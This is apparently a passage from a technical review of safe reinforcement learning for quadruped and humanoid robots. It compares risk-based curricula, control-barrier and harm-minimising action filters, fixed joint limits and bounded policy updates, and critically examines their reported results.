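Most of the methods so far change a limit, a penalty or a safeguard during training. This may be unnecessary if high-dimensional robots can learn under fixed safety limits, as they appear to in several recent projects. One project chooses what the robot practises, some correct its actions, and others optimise the policy under constant constraints. Many of them still change something else during training, such as the terrain or the strength of a penalty.

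### Practising where the worst outcomes are likely

A curriculum based on average performance puts little weight on rare but serious failures. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at ANYbotics, 2026) changes only how often the robot trains in each situation, keeping the reward and the learning algorithm the same.

The Predictive Safety Curricula (PSC) method assigns a cost to tilting the body by more than 60 degrees, folding the legs too close to the body, and hitting something with a thigh or lower leg. A safety critic predicts the total future cost from each state as 32 values, ranging from the best plausible outcome to the worst. PSC measures risk as the average of the two highest predicted costs, called the *tail average*.

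Suppose the critic makes these predictions for two kinds of terrain:

| Terrain | The 32 predicted costs | Mean | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | All 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stairs | Thirty of 1, two of 20 | 2.2 | 20 |

The slope is riskier by the mean, but the stairs have the higher tail average because the robot usually climbs them cleanly but sometimes hits them hard. PSC would therefore train more on the stairs. PSC averages these scores over recent episodes for each combination of terrain, difficulty and walking command. It makes 30% of its choices uniformly at random, so the robot keeps practising everywhere. PSC also replays random events, such as pushes, from risky episodes.

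Risk-weighted training does not limit violations while the robot is learning. It may well increase them, because it is designed to send the robot where it is likely to hit something. It therefore suits simulation much better than a physical robot.

Ovinnikov and colleagues tested PSC on the ANYmal-D, a quadruped with 12 joints, using six seeds. The strongest competing method was a learning-progress curriculum, which favours terrain where the policy's reward is improving. The table shows the percentage of simulated episodes that ended with the robot's torso hitting something.

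| Share of difficult terrain in the test | Learning progress | PSC | Learning progress, noisy sensors | PSC, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5.60 | 5.44 | 7.73 | 7.18 |
| Middle | 6.19 | 4.81 | 8.80 | 7.47 |
| Highest | 7.19 | 6.69 | 10.92 | 10.08 |

At the middle difficulty, PSC reduced failures by 22%, or 1.38 percentage points. The gains elsewhere were smaller, and even this one is uncertain because PSC's results had a standard deviation of 1.77 points between seeds.

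PSC's advantage also depends on how many of its highest predictions it averages. With the highest two, it succeeded 93.05% of the time over all six test conditions, compared with about 92.3% for the learning-progress curriculum. It did no better than the curriculum when it used only the highest prediction (92.25%) or averaged the highest four (91.80%) or seven (91.28%). With the mean of all 32, its success rate was 90.40%.

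The critic's tail averages do help identify dangerous states, however. The 10% of states with the highest tail averages led to a torso collision within two seconds 6.9 times as often as states in general.

The results on real robots are stronger. Three ANYmal-D policies per method, trained from different seeds, each crossed a 25 cm step 100 times. The robot hit the step with a shank in 10.7% of crossings with PSC, 29.0% with learning progress and 25.7% with the standard terrain curriculum. PSC had 63% fewer of these collisions than learning progress, and the fewest of the three methods in every seed. But the robot scuffed its feet twice as often with PSC as with learning progress, 29.0 times per 100 crossings against 14.3. The cost did not include foot contact, so scuffs did not lead PSC to assign extra practice.

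On a staircase, another ANYbotics robot hit a shank in 33 of 50 round trips with the standard curriculum and in none with PSC. Ovinnikov and colleagues did not test the learning-progress curriculum there.

PSC relies on a staged task, so it doesn't show that a robot can do without staging. A standard curriculum first makes the terrain harder as the policy improves, and PSC starts to prioritise risky terrain only after that curriculum reaches its highest level. The methods it was compared with used the same terrain curriculum, so PSC's gains are in addition to any from the curriculum. The safety penalties in the reward stayed constant, however, which suggests that a 12-joint robot can learn to walk under fixed penalties if the ground starts out easy.

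### Filtering actions during training: CBF-RL

A safety filter can enforce a constant limit from the first training step by correcting each unsafe action. Many filters use a *control barrier function* (CBF). This is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside, and for which some available command always satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

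Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle, the robot can approach no faster than $\alpha$ times that distance, so it has to slow down as it gets closer and never reaches the obstacle.

If the policy commands a velocity $v$, the condition becomes $\nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h$, where $\nabla h$ is the direction in which $h$ increases fastest. When a command fails this test, the smallest correction that fixes it is

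$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\, \nabla h$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the robot is 1 metre from an obstacle. The policy proposes moving towards it at 1.5 m/s and sideways at 0.5 m/s. The filter lowers the approach speed to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At half a metre, it would allow an approach speed of only 0.5 m/s. The speed limit depends on the robot's distance from the obstacle, but the rule that sets it can stay the same throughout training.

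In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) applied this filter during training and then removed it. They wanted a policy that would behave safely without it, because a filter on a real robot depends on noisy estimates of the robot's state. The formula needs no numerical optimisation, so it runs quickly in thousands of parallel simulations. They prove that the formula remains approximately valid when the simulator moves in discrete time steps, with an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter.

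Training with the filter alone does little to teach the policy to propose safe actions, because the filter corrects the unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues therefore also penalise proposals that violate the barrier condition or differ from the filtered action. They tested both components on a simulated agent navigating around obstacles in 1,000 random two-dimensional environments.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
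|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

An agent trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and without the filter it did worse than an agent trained with no safety mechanism. Nearly all of the safe behaviour that remained after the filter was removed came from the penalty, since adding the filter raised success by less than one percentage point. When the agent's movement was randomly disturbed, adding the filter raised success more, from 87.6% to 91.7%. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

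Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the 12 leg joints of the Unitree G1. The barriers included the robot's distance from an obstacle and the swinging foot's distance from the next stair riser. With no filter running, the real robot steered around obstacles even when the operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, while a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet on the risers. These were demonstrations without success rates, so they do not show how often the unfiltered policy would fail.

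Yang and colleagues describe no schedule for $\alpha$, the barriers or the penalty, so CBF-RL is a good example of a humanoid learning under a fixed rule. Removing the filter after training still changes the safeguards, much as the method of Turchetta and colleagues withdraws them, but it does so all at once. In the navigation test, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) used CBF-RL to help a 29-DoF G1 keep its balance while carrying loads. The barrier applied to the robot's capture point, as did the balance reward of Poddar and colleagues. In simulation, adding the barrier reduced a combined measure of imbalance by 35.7%. When the robot carried 10 kg in each arm, about twice the largest downward force in training, it tracked velocity commands more accurately with this controller than with any other tested. But the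 training forces grew gradually, so *HULK* also staged the task while leaving the safety mechanism in place.

*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) instead keeps the filter running on the finished robot. It gives an existing policy information about the filter's constraints and trains it further so that the policy and filter work together better.

### When no safe action exists: FAITH

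The barrier condition assumes that the robot can always do something safe, but after a hard push, a humanoid may have no way to avoid hitting a person beside it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that also works in such infeasible states and reports tests on a G1 with all 29 joints under control.

Safety is expressed by a harm function $H$, which has the opposite sign to a barrier function. $H$ is positive during a violation and increases with the violation's severity. From a feasible state, the aim is to maximize reward without $H$ ever becoming positive. From an infeasible state, the aim is to minimize the highest value of $H$, called the *peak harm*.

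In one of their test problems, the state is a single position and speed. The position must stay within 1 of the origin, and the strongest braking reduces speed by 1 per second. At position 0.5, moving outwards at speed 1, the system can stop exactly at the limit, so the state is feasible. At position 0.7 and the same speed, it can't stop before reaching 1.2, so the lowest possible peak harm is 0.2.

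A safety critic learns to estimate this lowest possible peak harm for any action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{H(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. If $Q$ is zero or less, the robot can take the action and still avoid every violation afterwards. Searching through 29-dimensional actions at every step would be slow, so a second network learns to make the correction directly. For a proposed action $a_{\text{nom}}$, it is trained to output the action $a$ that minimises

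$$\lVert a - a_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\{Q(s,a) + \delta,\ 0\}$$

The first term keeps the correction small and the second penalises predicted harm, with a safety margin $\delta$. The same formula covers feasible and infeasible states. Suppose a single command can range from −1 to 1, the policy proposes 0.8, and $\delta$ is zero. In the feasible state below, $Q = a - 0.5$, so commands up to 0.5 are safe. In the infeasible state, $Q = a + 2$, so every command causes harm and −1 causes the least.

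| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Command in the feasible state | Command in the infeasible state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 |

The filter lets some unsafe commands through if the weight is small. When the weight is large, it makes the smallest correction that yields a safe command or, if no command is safe, picks the least harmful one. The robot doesn't need to detect whether a safe command exists or switch to a recovery policy.

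Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm of the chosen action exceeds the minimum by at most $\text{diam}(\mathcal{A})^2/\lambda$, where $\text{diam}(\mathcal{A})$ is the greatest distance between two permitted actions. If every joint's command ranges from −1 to 1, the squared distance is 4 per joint, or 48 for 12 joints and 116 for 29, so a designer would have to raise $\lambda$ in proportion to the number of joints to keep the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the filter minimises the formula exactly, but a trained network does so only approximately.

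The task policy trains with PPO while the filter corrects its actions, and the policy's reward contains no penalty for entering the protected area. In the G1 tests, the robot had to keep every part of its body out of areas that represented people. Falling over did not count as a violation. The comparison method added a barrier filter, which adjusted only the commanded walking velocity, to a policy trained without it. Each figure covers 4,096 simulated episodes.

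| Method | Safe episodes, walking | Return, walking | Safe episodes, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Velocity filter, $\alpha = 0$ | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Velocity filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

For walking, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and had about two violations in 4,096 episodes. The velocity filter with $\alpha = 1$ kept practically the same return and had about 12 violations. A simple barrier on two velocities did almost as well as a filter on 29 joints, at least when the only danger was walking into something.

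The G1 learned to fall away from the protected area when pushed. In episodes where every method failed, it entered the area by 0.153 m on average, compared with 0.165 m for the best velocity filter. However, compared with the velocity filter at $\alpha = 0$, its return was 31% lower and its safety was less than one percentage point higher. The reported margins of error cover only variation between episodes, so they don't show whether this small safety gain would persist after retraining.

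Zhang and colleagues demonstrated both responses on the real G1, using boxes in place of a person. The robot regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. They did not measure safety rates on hardware, and none of their tests assessed how badly an impact would injure someone.

FAITH keeps the protected area fixed but tightens enforcement during training. The filter initially leaves actions almost unchanged, and $\lambda$ rises as training proceeds. This schedule resembles the rising penalties on Solo-12.

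Two ablations on small problems suggest that the final strictness matters more than the gradual start. Cutting the final $\lambda$ to a quarter of its normal value reduced the share of safe episodes in the position-and-speed problem from 100% to 0.01%. In the other ablation, new policies trained with a finished filter did nearly as well as those trained while the filter was still learning. In a simulated driving task, they stayed safe in every episode and earned 18.5, compared with 19.2. The policy did not need a lenient filter at the start, but it is unknown whether the filter itself needs the rising $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat these tests on the humanoid.

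### Constant limits on a humanoid's joints

Panchal and colleagues trained the G1 to walk smoothly under fixed limits. They argue that constraints tuned for quadrupeds often make humanoid policies too conservative or prevent training from converging, because far fewer policies can satisfy them on a humanoid.

They cite the BRUCE experiments for this claim, but Huang and colleagues say only that a smaller set of feasible policies may explain why extra constraints made training less stable. Results from one small robot are also weak evidence of what "often" happens on humanoids. In the G1 comparison, a policy trained with the termination method from Solo-12 did learn to walk, but the limits were chosen for the G1, so this result doesn't show whether a quadruped's limits would have worked.

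Panchal and colleagues gave the arms much stricter limits than the legs and waist, which have to react to uneven ground:

| Quantity | Arms | Legs and waist |
|---|---|---|
| Change in command | 5 rad/s | 20 rad/s |
| Joint acceleration | 20 rad/s² | 600 rad/s² |
| Joint torque | 4 N·m | 20 N·m |
| Joint speed | 1.5 rad/s | 10 rad/s |

As on Solo-12, a violation removes a fraction of all future reward, but here the fraction does not rise on a schedule. Throughout training, reaching an arm limit removes 50% and reaching a leg or waist limit removes 25%, and exceeding a limit removes more. An excess half as large as the largest recent one removes 75% for the arms and 62.5% for the legs and waist, compared with 2.5% at the start of training on Solo-12.

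The G1 learned to walk anyway, which is evidence that a humanoid can learn without a gentle start. But as on Solo-12, the penalty for a given violation grows as the policy improves. Panchal and colleagues also chose the limits by measuring the movements of a walking policy they already had, so they knew roughly what a walking G1 could achieve and had done part of the search for workable limits before this training began.

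The penalty starts before the robot reaches a limit, and the researchers varied how early it starts. The table gives the range of violation rates across four measures, which are acceleration and change in command for each half of the robot's body.

| Penalty starts at | Reward for following velocity commands | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without these limits | 39.02 | 5.1–7.9% |
| 90% of the limit | 37.20 | 0.16–0.19% |
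| 70% of the limit | 35.00 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 50% of the limit | 27.45 | 0.82–4.02% |

Starting the penalty at 70% of the limit reduced the reward by about 10%. Starting it at 50% reduced the reward by 30% and led to far more violations, because training became unstable. A limit that is too strict can therefore leave a humanoid less capable and less safe. Staging would have been worth trying here, by starting the penalty at 90% of the limit and gradually moving it down to 50%, but Panchal and colleagues did not test that.

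A policy trained with conventional smoothness rewards came close to the constrained policy in simulation, with a reward of 36.02 and violation rates from 0.15% to 0.31%. The difference was clearer on the real G1, where the arms' acceleration was 54% lower with the constrained policy. With an unfamiliar 1.2 kg load in one hand, the robot completed every run without help under the constrained policy, but an operator had to steady it under the comparison policy.

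Huang and colleagues also kept their limits constant on BRUCE, including an energy budget of 60 joules, which they found by a step-by-step search that started from an ordinary PPO policy. But the penalty for violating the limits increased during training. The Lagrange multipliers start at zero, so the robot begins almost unconstrained.

The comparison with P3O suggests that raising the multiplier gradually helps but is not essential. P3O used a constant penalty weight and met both constraints on average over ten seeds, but it took more updates. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the rising multiplier may not explain the whole difference in speed.

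### A bound on violations throughout training

A filter corrects the robot's actions. Mestres and colleagues apply a similar idea to changes in the policy itself. Let $V$ be the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds its budget, so a negative value means that the policy is safe. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, chooses the change $\xi$ to the policy's parameters that is closest to the direction that most improves reward, subject to

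$$\alpha V + \nabla V \cdot \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0$$

Without the last term, this is the earlier barrier condition with the policy's parameters in place of the robot's position. The closer a policy is to its cost limit, the less an update may raise its cost. The last term restricts large changes, whose effect on cost is harder to predict. In practice, the algorithm first computes an ordinary PPO update and keeps it if the condition holds.

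Their proven bound on the excess cost after $k$ updates of size $\eta$, which holds with high probability, is

$$V_k \le (1-\alpha\eta)^k\, V_0 + \bar c$$

if the first policy is unsafe. If it is safe, the excess never rises above $\bar c$, the floor set by estimation errors. A designer who wants to stay within the real budget can therefore tighten it by $\bar c$ in advance, which adds conservatism but no schedule.

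The guarantee is very weak at the settings used on the G1. With $\alpha = 0.00002$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the excess is only guaranteed to shrink to 0.99999 of its previous value with each update. The squatting policy trained for about 6,000 updates, after which 94% of the initial excess could remain, even before adding $\bar c$. The guarantee is much stronger at the settings for a small drone, where the factor is 0.985 and less than a quarter of the excess could remain after 100 updates.

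The required amount of data is also impractical to collect. It grows with the number of parameters in the policy network, and the squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters between its hidden layers alone. Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence over all 6,000 updates and accepts an error in the whole gradient as large as the maximum estimate for a single parameter. The formula then requires about 8 million episodes per update. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots, each of which contributed 24 steps.

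Another result links the cost budget to the probability of a violation in an episode. Mestres and colleagues aimed to keep this probability to at most 10% on the G1. But discounting gives late violations almost no weight, so with 500 steps per episode and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula multiplies this figure by about 30. The resulting limit is 299%, which doesn't constrain the probability because it is above 100%.

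Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are loose and that the policies were much safer in practice. The evidence that RSGF-RL works on a humanoid therefore comes from the experiments, and two of the three G1 tasks involved some staging. They lowered the ceiling for crawling, and they tripled the reward weight on forward speed while the robot learned to walk.

They list no such change for squatting. The robot's base had to stay at least 0.4 m above the ground from start to finish, and the policy learned to respect this limit over five seeds. The robot also had a recorded human squat to imitate, so it did not have to discover the movement. In the getting-up experiments, loose early limits helped most with that discovery.
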